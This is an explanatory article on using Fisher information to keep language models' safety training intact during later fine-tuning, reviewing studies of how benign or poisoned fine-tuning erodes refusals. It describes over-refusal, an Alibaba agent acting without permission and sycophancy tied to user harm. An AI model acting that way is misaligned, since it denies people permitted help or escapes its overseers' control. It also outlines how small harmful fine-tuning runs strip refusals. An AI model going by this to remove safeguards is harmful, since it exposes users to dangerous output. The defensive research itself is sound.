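# Using Fisher information to protect safety training during later fine-tuning

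## What is being protected, and from what?

Developers train large language models to refuse harmful requests, but later training on unrelated material, even school maths problems, can weaken the refusals. Researchers have tried to prevent this using Fisher information, a statistical quantity that measures how strongly a model's outputs respond to small changes in its parameters. If it can identify the parameter changes that would weaken refusals, later training could avoid them and still teach the maths.

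### Weights, training and refusal

A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The probabilities depend on the model's weights, the adjustable numbers inside it. LLaMA2-7B, a 2023 model from Meta used in much of this research, has about seven billion of them. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, a number that falls as the model gives more probability to the text its trainers want. The gradient of the loss lists, for every weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. Each training step moves every weight a small distance in the direction that lowers the loss, and training repeats this thousands or millions of times. An ability that the loss doesn't measure may improve, get worse or stay the same.

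Fine-tuning runs the same procedure on an already trained model, with a smaller dataset. Google Cloud, which sells it as a service, describes the standard version as shrinking the gap between what the model predicts and the answers in a labelled dataset. Safety training is itself a kind of fine-tuning. In its simplest form a developer collects harmful requests, writes a refusal for each and trains the model to produce the refusals; in other forms people compare pairs of answers, and the developer trains the model towards the ones they prefer. Afterwards, when someone asks for bomb-making instructions, the model puts most of its probability on an opening such as "Sorry, I cannot help". That tendency sits in the same weights as the model's grammar and arithmetic. (Companies often put separate filters around a model as well, but those are different programs, and fine-tuning the model leaves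 them alone.)

In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) trained the plain LLaMA2-7B on 10,000 examples from WildJailbreak, a public safety dataset. Half were harmful requests with detailed refusals. The other half were harmless requests that merely look alarming, included so that the model would not learn to refuse whenever it saw a frightening word. The resulting safety-trained model, before any later fine-tuning, is the reference model. They then fine-tuned it on 5,000 problems from GSM8K, a collection of multi-step maths word problems. At five problems per step and three passes through the data, that comes to about 3,000 small changes to the weights. The problems contain nothing harmful and no refusals, so the loss measures only how well the model does maths. A model could in principle finish this training good at maths and willing to explain how to build a bomb.

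Catastrophic forgetting is when a model loses an old skill while training on a new one, and continual learning is the field that tries to prevent it. Alssum and colleagues treat their maths case as a continual learning problem with two tasks, first refusing and then maths, where the model should learn the maths while its loss on the safety examples stays about the same. Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, use the same description for safety that fades during tuning on harmless instructions. The description fits less well if the new data includes harmful requests with compliant answers, because the model is then doing more than forgetting, as those examples directly contradict its safety training.

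Many experiments in this area, including the maths case, do not adjust all seven billion weights. They use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. A typical weight matrix in LLaMA2-7B has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or nearly 17 million numbers. At rank 8, the setting that Alssum and colleagues chose, LoRA represents the change to such a matrix as the product of two thin matrices with about 65,000 numbers between them. This reduces the hardware needed and lets several teams share one copy of the core model, as SiliconANGLE (2025) noted. Freezing the original weights does not protect the safety training, because the model computes with the sum of those weights and the addition, and a small addition in the wrong direction can change the output a lot. Deleting the addition restores the reference model but also removes the maths training.

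### Making some changes expensive

The proposal is to measure, before the maths training starts, which changes to the weights would alter the model's safety behaviour, and then to penalise those changes during training. The developer runs the reference model on a set of harmful requests and computes its Fisher information, which measures how sharply the answers shift when the weights move. The fine-tuning loss then gets a second term, a penalty that grows as the weights leave their old values, steeply where safety behaviour is sensitive and hardly at all elsewhere. Elastic weight consolidation, an early and widely used method of this type, sets the penalty separately for each weight. Changes that help with maths and leave refusals alone now add almost no penalty, so training favours them over changes that disturb refusals, unless the latter improve maths enough to outweigh the penalty. This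 leaves the model more room to learn than holding every weight close to its old value would. Whether it works depends on there being enough ways to change the weights without affecting safety, and on the measurement still being accurate after the weights have moved.

### Who writes the loss

A penalty is a term in the loss, so it protects a model only if whoever runs the fine-tuning includes it. Three situations differ in whether that person does.

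The easiest case is benign fine-tuning by a cooperative developer. Suppose a company that makes homework software downloads a safety-trained model and tunes it on its own maths problems. This could weaken the safety training by accident. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Tseng and colleagues, 2026) counts accidental changes as well as deliberate ones among the unsafe modifications that open models need to withstand. The company controls the data and the loss, so it can apply the penalty itself, but it may lack the safety examples needed to compute it. If the original developer has kept its examples private, the company has to use a public set such as WildJailbreak, which may not exercise the same behaviour.

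In fine-tuning as a service, a provider does the safety training and runs the fine-tuning, and a customer uploads the data. *Antibody* (2026), a paper on defences for this setting, assumes that the provider fully controls the training but that the customer may include harmful examples, deliberately or not. In the poisoned version of their maths case, Alssum and colleagues made a tenth of the data harmful, about 500 of 5,000 examples. The provider can add the penalty, and the customer cannot remove it. But protecting the safety training is harder here than at the homework company, where the maths loss doesn't depend on refusals and training can avoid the changes that the penalty resists. Poisoned data reward those changes, so the outcome depends on whether the fine-tuning loss or the penalty is stronger.

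In November 2025, Google and OpenAI offered fine-tuning of several of their own closed models, and Anthropic offered it for one older, smaller model through Amazon, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Protecting Safeguards from Fine tuning* (2025). OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning platform. It stopped admitting new organizations in May 2026, and remaining customers will be unable to start new jobs from 6 January 2027, according to OpenAI's *Deprecations* page. Amazon is adding models. Its service already included Llama, Qwen and gpt-oss, and it has added Google's Gemma 4, according to AWS's *Amazon SageMaker AI now supports serverless model customization for Gemma 4 models* (2026). Anyone can download these open-weight models, so a customer who wants to avoid the provider's penalty can train the same model independently without it.

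Using Fisher information during fine-tuning cannot protect safety training from a user who holds the weights. Developers cannot recall weights once they have released them, as Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) point out. *A Few Steps Further* (2026) notes that an attacker then controls the data, the objective, the optimizer, the learning-rate schedule and the number of updates. The penalty is part of the objective, so the attacker can leave it out, however well the Fisher information is computed. A defence against such an attacker has to be built into the weights before release. In 2025, the Future of Life Institute found no tamper-resistant safeguards in any of the released weights it listed, including Meta's Llama 4 and OpenAI's gpt-oss.

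The person who writes the loss may not own the computers. In July 2026, Thinking Machines released its first model, Inkling, both as a download and on Tinker, its hosted fine-tuning service, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026). Tinker resembles the provider's situation in that the company runs the training, but customers can write the loss themselves, as Thinking Machines' *Custom Loss Functions* explains, and can download the trained weights. Unless the company adds a penalty of its own, a Tinker customer can leave one out as freely as someone fine-tuning the model on their own machine.

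### Counting failures

The usual measure of whether safety has survived is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful test prompts to which the model gives an unsafe answer. Despite the name, the prompts are often plain harmful requests with no trick in them. Alssum and colleagues average the ASR over three sets of prompts and judge each answer with Llama-Guard-3-8B, a language model that Meta trained to tell safe text from unsafe.

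That verdict is less solid than the single percentage suggests. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) reviewed 76 papers and found that they judged success using classifiers, prompted language models, human readers or searches for refusal phrases. A phrase search counts any answer without a refusal phrase as a successful attack, including an obvious joke about a pizza-powered Tesla in reply to a request for fake news. The researchers then ran eight automated evaluators on the same 1,040 answers, 48 of which a human annotator had marked as successful attacks. OpenAI's moderation tool missed 35 of the 48. It has no category for misinformation, and 23 of the misses were answers to misinformation requests. It also flagged 45 answers that the annotator had passed, many of them refusals to help with bombs or weapons. The ASR also depends on the scoring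 threshold. For one judge that rates harm from 1 to 5, it was 4.6% when scores of 3 or more counted as successes and 1.3% when only 5s did.

Some of this is error. Some of it is disagreement about whether to count every answer that does what the user asked or only answers that could hurt someone. A bomb recipe that would not work counts under the first definition but not the second.

Automated judges may also be less reliable when comparing a model before and after fine-tuning, because fine-tuning changes the style of its answers. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that judges with a good record of agreeing with people can fall close to chance on answers from unfamiliar models or in unusual styles. A model fine-tuned on 5,000 maths problems may answer in short, numbered steps, and a judge could wrongly mark those answers as harmful or safe. The human labellers in that study saw only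 answers that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful, so the study is good evidence of false alarms but weak evidence about misses. In *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025), two experts rechecked 270 answers and found 26 that they considered harmful in subtle ways but the automated judge had passed. On the paper's figures, that is about 13% of the harmful answers in the sample. A difference of two or three points between methods may therefore be an artefact of the judge, though a gap of fifty points is much harder to explain that way.

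A model that refuses everything has an ASR of zero, so careful experiments also measure over-refusal, the share of harmless prompts that the model refuses. The prompts used for this test look dangerous. For example, XSTest, which Pham and colleagues use, includes "How can I kill a Python process?", a question about stopping a computer program. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) explains that strengthening a model's safety training can make it refuse more of these questions as well as more harmful ones. The benchmark in *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) includes both harmless and unsafe prompts of the same type, so a tester can check that the model still tells them apart.

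Researchers also have to choose what counts as a refusal. *Dialectics of Alignment* (2026) compares the opening of each answer with stock refusal phrases, so an answer that apologizes and then helps still counts as a refusal. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) instead has a judge rate answers on a five-point scale, from a direct answer, through hedged partial answers, to a reply that scolds the user or ends the conversation. Tests of penalty methods also need to measure performance on the new task, because a penalty strong enough to keep every weight fixed would preserve refusals perfectly but prevent the model from learning any maths.

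### Refusal and the rest of safety

Alssum and colleagues define safety alignment broadly, as consistent respect for ethical and policy constraints, but they test whether the model refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones. A model can be safe without refusing, and Pham and colleagues' scheme for classifying answers includes a category for compliant but safe replies to harmful requests. A model can also refuse every request for help building a bomb and still be unsafe in ways that such tests don't measure. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), in which a panel of reviewers grades AI companies, cites lawsuits that link chatbots to self-harm and wrongful deaths, and an incident in which an Alibaba agent acted without permission. One reviewer said the cases of psychosis and suicide arguably show alignment working "too well", through sycophancy, a model's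 tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Several reviewers stressed that strong benchmark scores coexist with serious harm in use.

This matters for Fisher information because the measurement directly covers only the behavior in the data used to compute it. If a developer runs the reference model on requests for weapons, the result shows which weight changes would disturb its answers to those requests. It gives no direct information about flattery, or about an agent that deletes files without asking, unless the data includes such cases. The mathematics allows them to be included, but that would take examples of good conduct over a long conversation or task, which are much harder to write and score than a one-line refusal.

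## How easily does later fine-tuning weaken safety behaviour?

Researchers have mostly studied how fine-tuning affects safety by measuring refusal before and after it. The losses they report range from almost none to most of a model's refusals. Much of this variation comes from how they ran the training, which matters when judging any method meant to prevent the loss.

Much later work builds on the experiments in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023). They fine-tuned two chat models that already refused harmful requests, Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, using OpenAI's own fine-tuning service for the latter. Before and after fine-tuning, they gave each model 330 harmful instructions covering 11 categories of use that Meta or OpenAI prohibits. GPT-4 scored every answer from 1 to 5 for harm, and the harmfulness rate is the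 share of answers that scored 5.

They first trained the models on ten harmful requests paired with compliant answers, repeating the set five times. The harmfulness rate rose from 1.8% to 88.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 50.0% for Llama-2. The Llama-2 run took only five training steps. The GPT-3.5 run cost less than 20 cents, and OpenAI's checks on uploaded data did not stop it. They also used ten examples that contained nothing harmful but trained the models to play an absolutely obedient assistant. In tests that kept the same persona, the rate rose to as much as 87.3% for GPT-3.5 and 72.1% for Llama-2.

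Fine-tuning on ordinary data weakened safety less. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned both models for one pass on Alpaca and on Dolly, two public collections of everyday instructions with helpful answers. Alpaca raised the harmfulness rate from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2. Dolly raised it from 4.5% to 23.9% for GPT-3.5 and from 0.6% to 12.1% for Llama-2. The models consistently complied more often with requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning than with other harmful requests, so a developer who tested only requests for weapons could have missed much of the damage.

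GPT-3.5 Turbo is now several generations old, and there is still little published evidence from providers' fine-tuning services. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) also fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, but they left it out of their main comparison because users can see and control little of the process. Most newer measurements come from models whose weights anyone can download.

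### Newer and larger models

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Offset Learning*, found that fine-tuning on ordinary data caused almost no loss of safety. They used LoRA to fine-tune three newer models, of 3 to 8 billion parameters, on Alpaca examples. They then tested the models on AdvBench, a standard set of 520 harmful prompts, using a five-point harm scale on which 1 is a clear refusal. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's average score rose from 1.01 before fine-tuning to 1.13 after 300 steps. The other two models ended at 1.04 and 1.00.

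Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, fine-tuned the same Llama model on Alpaca and got nearly the opposite result. After 100 examples, the model's ASR on another set of harmful prompts rose from 6.2% to 75.4%. It reached 85.7% in a version that had received extra safety training, though a few safety examples restored the refusals. The main difference from Wang and colleagues' run is that Guo and colleagues adjusted all the weights. When they used LoRA on 100 examples instead, the ASR was 2.4%.

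Their full-training runs look harsh. At 20 examples per step and five passes, training on 100 examples takes 25 steps, and this lowered the model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, from 68.6% to 55.0%. Training on 5,000 examples lowered it to 28.0%, close to the roughly 25% expected from guessing. A company would probably discard that model before anyone sent it a harmful request. But Qwen2.5-7B lost under five points on MMLU after 100 examples, and its ASR still rose from 7.3% to 63.6%, so general damage can't be the whole explanation.

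Fine-tuning sometimes makes small models refuse more often. Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, trained six models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 1,000 harmless examples, in English and in eight translations. Afterwards, Qwen3-0.6B complied with fewer harmful requests in almost every language, but it also complied with fewer harmless ones, so it may simply have got worse. Gemma-3-1B, however, often complied with twice as many harmful requests as before. Compliance mostly changed less in the larger models, with exceptions that an English test would have missed. After training in Portuguese, Gemma-3-4B complied with four times as many harmful requests in Portuguese as before.

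Nikkumbh, Kang and Pham (2026), in *Lost in Refusal*, found a similar gap in safety testing and checked it with human readers. They fine-tuned a 3.35-billion-parameter model on 1,800 harmless instructions in English, Korean and Chinese. An automated judge flagged 5.2% of the model's Korean answers to harmful prompts before fine-tuning and 17.9% after, with no detected change in English. The Korean rise appeared even when the training data contained no Korean. Three native speakers from outside the team then read a sample of answers without knowing which model had written them. All three found a rise, but only about 40% to 75% as large as the judge's, so the many studies that rely on a judge alone may overstate such changes.

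Evidence above 8 billion parameters is sparse. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a test of medical safety in Japanese conversations, compares two general models with published medical versions of them. The safety score fell from 5.60 to 4.50 for Qwen3-8B and from 6.40 to 4.85 for Qwen3-32B. The larger model lost more, but two models are too few to establish a trend, and the comparison covers only finished models that others had trained. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) reports that, among other medical models, UltraMedical was safer than the model it started from, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe were less safe than theirs.

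### What makes the loss larger or smaller

LoRA weakens safety less than full training does, but the damage grows with more data. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, the ASR of the LoRA-tuned Llama model rose from 2.4% after 100 examples to 44.8% after 5,000. Its MMLU score was still 65.3%, so a developer who checked only general ability would have seen little wrong. The same increase in data raised Qwen2.5-7B's ASR only from 4.5% to 9.1%. With full training, most of the damage occurred within the first 100 examples, and the other 4,900 did not increase the ASR.

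The content of the data matters as well as the amount. Fraser and colleagues had Llama-3.2-1B write its own answers to the Alpaca and Dolly questions, then fine-tuned it on them. The training procedure was otherwise the same, but the model became much less harmful than when it was trained on the original answers. Most of the harm therefore comes from training the model towards answers it would not have given, rather than from the procedure itself.

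Wang and colleagues' main experiment also supports this. They trained models to give ordinary helpful answers to harmless questions that the models initially tended to refuse. On AdvBench, the average harm score rose to between 2.08 and 2.82 on the five-point scale, compared with 1.00 to 1.13 after training on ordinary Alpaca data. The models had learned to answer where they would have refused, and they did the same with harmful requests. This did not happen when the models could instead learn a narrow rule for the training questions. A homework company's maths problems may be less dangerous than they could be because a safety-trained model has no reason to refuse them.

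Several groups have tried to identify the risky examples in advance. Fraser and colleagues report that He and colleagues (2024) found the most harm came from examples with lists, bullet points or mathematical formats, which homework data is likely to contain. *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* (2025) proposes that the damage comes disproportionately from outliers, harmless examples that are far from the rest. In models that take speech as input, *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on selected harmless recordings raised the success rate of attacks from single digits to as much as 87.12%. *DataShield* (2026) ranks harmless examples by how far they shift a model's internal state towards compliance, and training on the 1,000 lowest-ranked examples left models safer than they were before.

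Filtering has limits. Guo and colleagues used two published ranking methods to choose the 100 Alpaca examples whose gradients conflicted least with safety. Llama's ASR was 76.2% after training on random examples, 52.7% with the first method and 66.7% with the second. On a version of the model with more safety training, the second method did worse than random choice. These were the harsh full-training runs, so the test may be unfair to filtering, but it suggests that removing a few bad examples will not preserve safety when fine-tuning is badly run.

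How far the weights move matters too. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models*, proved a simple bound for training that keeps the weights within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the reference model:

$$G(\theta) \le G(\theta_0) + L\,\varepsilon$$

Here $\theta_0$ is the reference model's weights and $\theta$ is the fine-tuned model's weights. $G$ is the gap between a model's loss on the safety data and the lowest loss possible, and $L$ limits how fast that loss can change near the reference model. Halving the distance between $\theta$ and $\theta_0$ halves the worst-case increase in the loss. But $L$ has to cover the steepest direction, so when the weights move in a flat direction, where the loss changes little, it rises far less than the bound allows. The experiments used general instructions in place of refusals, so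 they test the mathematics more than safety.

Nikkumbh and colleagues' results suggest that such flat directions are common. In one run, fine-tuning raised the share of flagged Korean answers by 14.1 points. When they replaced that update with random weight changes of the same size in every part of the network, the share did not detectably change. This is encouraging for Fisher information, which would be little use if all weight changes of the same size did equal harm. It is less clear that a model can learn the new task while its weights change only in the harmless directions.

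### Damage that refusal tests may miss

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow task can change its behaviour on unrelated subjects. Betley and colleagues (2025), whose work Fraser and colleagues describe, fine-tuned a model to write insecure code and found that it gave misaligned answers to many unrelated questions, which they called emergent misalignment. The attack success rate (ASR) measures this poorly, because its prompts are harmful requests and the misaligned behaviour can appear in answers to harmless ones.

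*Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026) gives an example from a model that reads images. After narrow training on a set of faces, the model answered a general question about a picture by describing a skydiving scene that was not there. After further training on harmless data, it gave a judgmental, stereotyped description instead, and the misalignment score fell from 95 to 55, still above normal. This is one example, and the skydiving answer looks more like a broken model than a malicious one. However, a test that counts refusals would not detect a problem in either answer.

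### Is careless training to blame?

Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, argue that much of the reported loss of safety comes from poor training choices. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on Dolly with default settings and measured an attack success rate (ASR) of 15.96% on AdvBench, or 83 unsafe answers out of 520. They then varied the learning rate (how far each step moves the weights), the batch size (how many examples are processed together), the number of batches whose gradients are combined before each step, and the number of passes through the data. The best combination cut the ASR to 4.62%, or 24 unsafe answers. The model's score on MT-Bench, which tests instruction following, rose from 4.46 to 4.89 out of 10, so the model was not safer simply because it had learned less.

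Kim and colleagues suggest that safety occupies a narrower region of weight space than general ability. A gradient averaged over a small batch is noisy, so it pushes the weights partly in directions unrelated to the task. With a high learning rate, this can move the model out of the safe region early, and more training doesn't bring it back. Larger batches cancel some of the noise, and a lower learning rate limits its effect. Kim and colleagues also added random noise directly to the weights and found that refusals disappeared well before general ability did. This need not contradict Nikkumbh and colleagues, since large enough noise will damage any behaviour.

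Qi and colleagues had found that high learning rates and small batches weakened safety more, but that safety also declined with Meta's recommended settings. Kim and colleagues describe their default, a batch size of 8 on each of two processors, as Qi and colleagues' setting. But the benign Llama-2 runs in Qi and colleagues' 2023 paper used batches of 128, and the harmfulness rate still rose to 12.1% after fine-tuning on Dolly and 16.1% after fine-tuning on Alpaca, so small batches can't explain the original result. The two papers' percentages aren't directly comparable because they use different prompts and judges.

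Kim and colleagues then propose averaging the weights during training, so that no single step can change the model abruptly. Alongside the weights $\theta_t$ at step $t$, the computer keeps a running average:

$$\bar\theta_t = \eta\,\bar\theta_{t-1} + (1-\eta)\,\theta_t$$

The average starts at the reference model, and $\eta$ sets how much of the old average is kept at each step. This averaging reduced the attack success rate on Dolly to 2.70% without using safety examples, while a plain penalty on moving the weights reduced it only to 14.42%. The MT-Bench score was 4.33, slightly below that of the default run.

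It is not obvious why this averaging works. Kim and colleagues report using $\eta$ = 0.25 for their best result and 0.1 elsewhere. At 0.25, the reference model's share of the average is a quarter after one step and less than a thousandth after five. If the formula is applied as written, the result is close to the newest weights, which should be nearly as unsafe as those from the default run. However, they also describe applying the momentum to the original model's parameters, so their actual procedure may keep pulling the weights back towards the reference model. They report that blending the fine-tuned weights with the original ones also lowered the ASR, which is easier to explain because blending moves the weights directly back towards the original model.

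The results on other models and prompts, all after training on Dolly, show how much of the problem remains:

| Model | Test prompts | Default settings | Tuned settings | Weight averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | AdvBench | 16.0% | 4.6% | 2.5% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | AdvBench | 63.5% | 13.3% | 3.1% |
| Phi-3-3B | AdvBench | 49.0% | 18.3% | 1.5% |
| Llama-2-7B | WildJailbreak | 57.5% | 48.9% | 37.3% |
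| Qwen2.5-3B | WildJailbreak | 83.1% | 66.7% | 70.6% |
| Phi-3-3B | WildJailbreak | 80.0% | 65.7% | 49.4% |

*ASR in Kim and colleagues' experiments; lower is safer. Their separate Dolly comparison gives 2.7% for Llama-2 with weight averaging.*

Tuning clearly reduces the loss of safety on plain harmful requests but doesn't eliminate it. The tuned Qwen and Phi models still answered 13% and 18% of the AdvBench prompts unsafely. On WildJailbreak, whose harmful prompts use tricks to get past refusals, the rates of unsafe answers all remain high. Some of that may predate the fine-tuning, but the published results don't include the original models' scores, so readers can't tell how much safety was lost. The tuned Llama model also did worse on WildJailbreak's harmless prompts, scoring 74.8% against 80.5% for the default run, which suggests that some of its safety improvement comes from over-refusal.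 Weight averaging kept that score at 80.0%.

The drop from 16% to 5% also depends on a search for refusal phrases. *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains* (2026) warns that such searches undercount refusals in fine-tuned models, by an amount that depends on each model's style. Kim and colleagues' list can also overcount them, because it treats any answer containing "illegal" or "Hello!" as safe. The improvement is probably real, because GPT-4o's average harm score on the same Dolly comparison fell from 1.59 to 1.34 with tuning and to 1.02 with averaging.

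### The run to beat

A protective method therefore has to beat a well-tuned ordinary fine-tuning run. If a Fisher-weighted penalty cuts the attack success rate from 16% to 5%, it only matches what Kim and colleagues achieved by changing the training settings, without any safety examples. Ordinary LoRA is also a strong baseline. In their tests, its attack success rate on AdvBench was 3.7%, lower than that of the tuned full fine-tuning run.

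The runs being compared also have to perform equally well on the new task, so that a penalised run doesn't look safer only because it learned less maths. To isolate the contribution of Fisher information, one could shuffle its values among the weights and train again with a penalty of the same overall strength. If the shuffled penalty protected refusals equally well, the Fisher information would be adding nothing. Each version also needs several runs. Fraser and colleagues found that identical training of Llama-3.2-1B on Dolly could leave it fulfilling 73% or 82% of harmful requests, depending only on the random seed and the sampling of answers.

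Kim and colleagues found good settings by trial and error, which takes many training runs and a safety test after each one. A penalty that worked at its first setting would avoid that repetition, even if the attack success rate ended up the same. The clearest room for improvement is in cases like Guo and colleagues' LoRA run on 5,000 examples, where the model kept almost all of its general knowledge but the attack success rate still reached 44.8%.

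## How does Fisher information become a penalty on weight changes?

In Kim and colleagues' experiments, a plain penalty on weight changes barely reduced the attack success rate (ASR). Such a penalty treats all changes of the same size alike, although many of them don't affect refusals. With Fisher information, the penalty can instead depend on how much the model's answers change.

### From a change in weights to a change in answers

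Let $\theta_0$ be the reference model's weights in one long list, $\Delta\theta$ a change to them, and $p_\theta(y\mid x)$ the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The KL divergence measures how far the changed model's answers are from the reference model's:

$$D(\Delta\theta)=\mathbb{E}_x\left[\sum_y p_{\theta_0}(y\mid x)\,\log\frac{p_{\theta_0}(y\mid x)}{p_{\theta_0+\Delta\theta}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

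Here $\mathbb{E}_x$ is an average over the safety prompts. For each possible answer, the logarithm compares the old probability with the new one, and the sum puts more weight on answers that the reference model gives often. $D$ is zero if every answer keeps its old probability and positive otherwise.

Nobody can compute $D$ for every possible change to seven billion weights. For small changes, though, a simple formula comes close, and Pascanu and Bengio (2013), in *Revisiting natural gradient for deep networks*, derive it in a few steps. The first is to approximate the new log-probability by its value, slope and curvature at $\theta_0$:

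$$\log p_{\theta_0+\Delta\theta}\approx\log p_{\theta_0}+(\nabla\log p_{\theta_0})^\top\Delta\theta+\tfrac12\,\Delta\theta^\top(\nabla^2\log p_{\theta_0})\,\Delta\theta$$

The symbol $\nabla$ stands for the gradient, and $\nabla^2$ for the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient itself changes. Putting this into $D$ cancels the two copies of $\log p_{\theta_0}$ and leaves a first-order and a second-order term:

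$$D\approx-\,\mathbb{E}[\nabla\log p_{\theta_0}]^\top\Delta\theta-\tfrac12\,\Delta\theta^\top\,\mathbb{E}[\nabla^2\log p_{\theta_0}]\,\Delta\theta$$

The averages now run over the prompts and over the answers that the reference model itself would give. The first-order term is zero. Since $\nabla\log p=\nabla p/p$,

$$\sum_y p\,\nabla\log p=\sum_y\nabla p=\nabla\sum_y p=\nabla 1=0$$

Probabilities always add up to one, so whatever probability a weight change adds to some answers, it removes from others. Another way to see why the slope of $D$ is zero at the reference model is that $D$ is never negative and equals zero there, so the reference model is a minimum.

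For the second-order term, the rules of differentiation give

$$\nabla^2\log p=\frac{\nabla^2p}{p}-(\nabla\log p)(\nabla\log p)^\top$$

The average of the first part is zero for the same reason as before. The second part gives the Fisher information matrix $F$, and with it the formula for small changes:

$$F=\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_{\theta_0}}\!\left[(\nabla\log p_{\theta_0})(\nabla\log p_{\theta_0})^\top\right],\qquad D(\Delta\theta)\approx\tfrac12\,\Delta\theta^\top F\,\Delta\theta$$

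To estimate $F$, a developer gives the reference model a harmful prompt, samples an answer and computes the gradient of that answer's log-probability. Multiplying the $i$th and $j$th entries of the gradient gives the entry of the matrix in row $i$ and column $j$. The developer then averages these matrices over many prompts and answers. This requires no written refusals, because the model supplies the answers. (Many implementations use answers from the dataset instead, which gives the empirical Fisher, a different matrix with errors of its own.)

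Suppose a model has a single weight $s$ and can only refuse a request for bomb-making instructions or comply with it. The weight is the log-odds of refusing, so the probability of refusal is $p=1/(1+e^{-s})$. At $s=4.6$, $p$ is 0.99. The gradient of the log-probability is $1-p=0.01$ for a refusal and $-p=-0.99$ for compliance. Its average over the model's own answers is $0.99\times0.01-0.01\times0.99=0$, as the derivation requires. The average of its square, $p(1-p)=0.0099$, is the Fisher information. If fine-tuning lowers $s$ by 0.5, the probability of refusal falls to 0.984. The formula gives a divergence of $\tfrac12\times0.0099\times0.5^2=0.0012$, and the exact value is 0.0015.

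The KL divergence between two models generally depends on their order, but *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method* (Martens, 2014) shows that the second-order term is the same either way. The order therefore doesn't matter for small changes.

### Stiff directions and flat ones

In a real model the weights interact, and the off-diagonal entries of $F$ record how. Suppose that two weights have the Fisher matrix

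$$F=\begin{pmatrix}5&4\\4&5\end{pmatrix}$$

Raising both weights by 0.1 gives a divergence of 0.09. Raising one and lowering the other by the same amount gives 0.01, because their effects on the answers mostly cancel. The diagonal entries are both 5, so a method that keeps only the diagonal would penalize the two changes equally.

The eigenvectors of $F$ are the directions that separate these effects. In this example they are "both up together" and "one up, one down", and their eigenvalues are 9 and 1. In general, if $v_k$ are the eigenvectors, $\mu_k$ their eigenvalues and $c_k$ the distance that $\Delta\theta$ moves along $v_k$, then

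$$D(\Delta\theta)\approx\tfrac12\sum_k\mu_k\,c_k^2$$

A small step in a direction with a large eigenvalue, called a stiff direction, changes the answers a lot. A direction with an eigenvalue near zero is called flat. The sensitive subspace is the span of the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) applies this definition to safety and other kinds of alignment. It also calculates that a random step of length $\eta$ in a model with $n$ weights has an average penalty of about $\eta^2/2n$ times the sum of all the eigenvalues. If only a few eigenvalues are large, that sum divided by billions of weights is tiny. This would fit Nikkumbh and colleagues' finding that random changes did no detectable damage, but the average does not apply to fine-tuning, because its steps are not random.

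Researchers call this a geometry because $F$ supplies a new measure of length. Ordinary distance depends only on the size of the weight changes, while the Fisher length, $\sqrt{\Delta\theta^\top F\,\Delta\theta}$, depends on how much those changes affect the answers. The points at equal Fisher length from the reference model therefore form an ellipsoid, long in the flat directions and short in the stiff ones. $F$ changes with the weights, so the measure of length varies too, as the scale does across a map of a curved surface. Mathematicians call such a space a Riemannian manifold.

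One benefit of the Fisher length is that it doesn't depend on the units of the weights. If a programmer stores a weight as a number ten times as large and adjusts the rest of the program to compensate, the model's answers stay the same. The plain squared distance for any change to that weight becomes a hundred times as large, but the Fisher entry becomes a hundred times smaller, so the Fisher length does not change.

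### When the Fisher matrix is the curvature of the safety loss

So far $F$ describes how far the answers move from the reference model's, regardless of their quality. A developer also wants to know how much the safety loss rises, and the curvature of that loss is its Hessian $H$. Martens shows that $F$ and $H$ are averages of the same second derivatives, $F$ over answers sampled from the model and $H$ over answers in the safety data. They are therefore equal when the model gives each answer exactly as often as it occurs in the data. *Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning* (2016) describes the same relationship as a limit, with $F$ approaching $H$ as the model's distribution approaches the true one.

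Martens' analysis also shows how $H$ and $F$ differ before that point. For a model that chooses from a list of options, as a language model chooses each token, $H$ equals $F$ plus a correction. The correction multiplies each prediction error, which is the model's probability for a token minus the token's frequency in the data, by the curvature of the model's score for that token. When the predictions are good, the errors are small, and the correction is usually small too. When they are bad, $H$ can have negative eigenvalues, meaning that the loss curves downwards in some directions. A penalty that used $H$ would then reward moving away from the reference model in those directions. $F$ never has negative eigenvalues, so it is safer to use in a penalty.

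### Elastic weight consolidation

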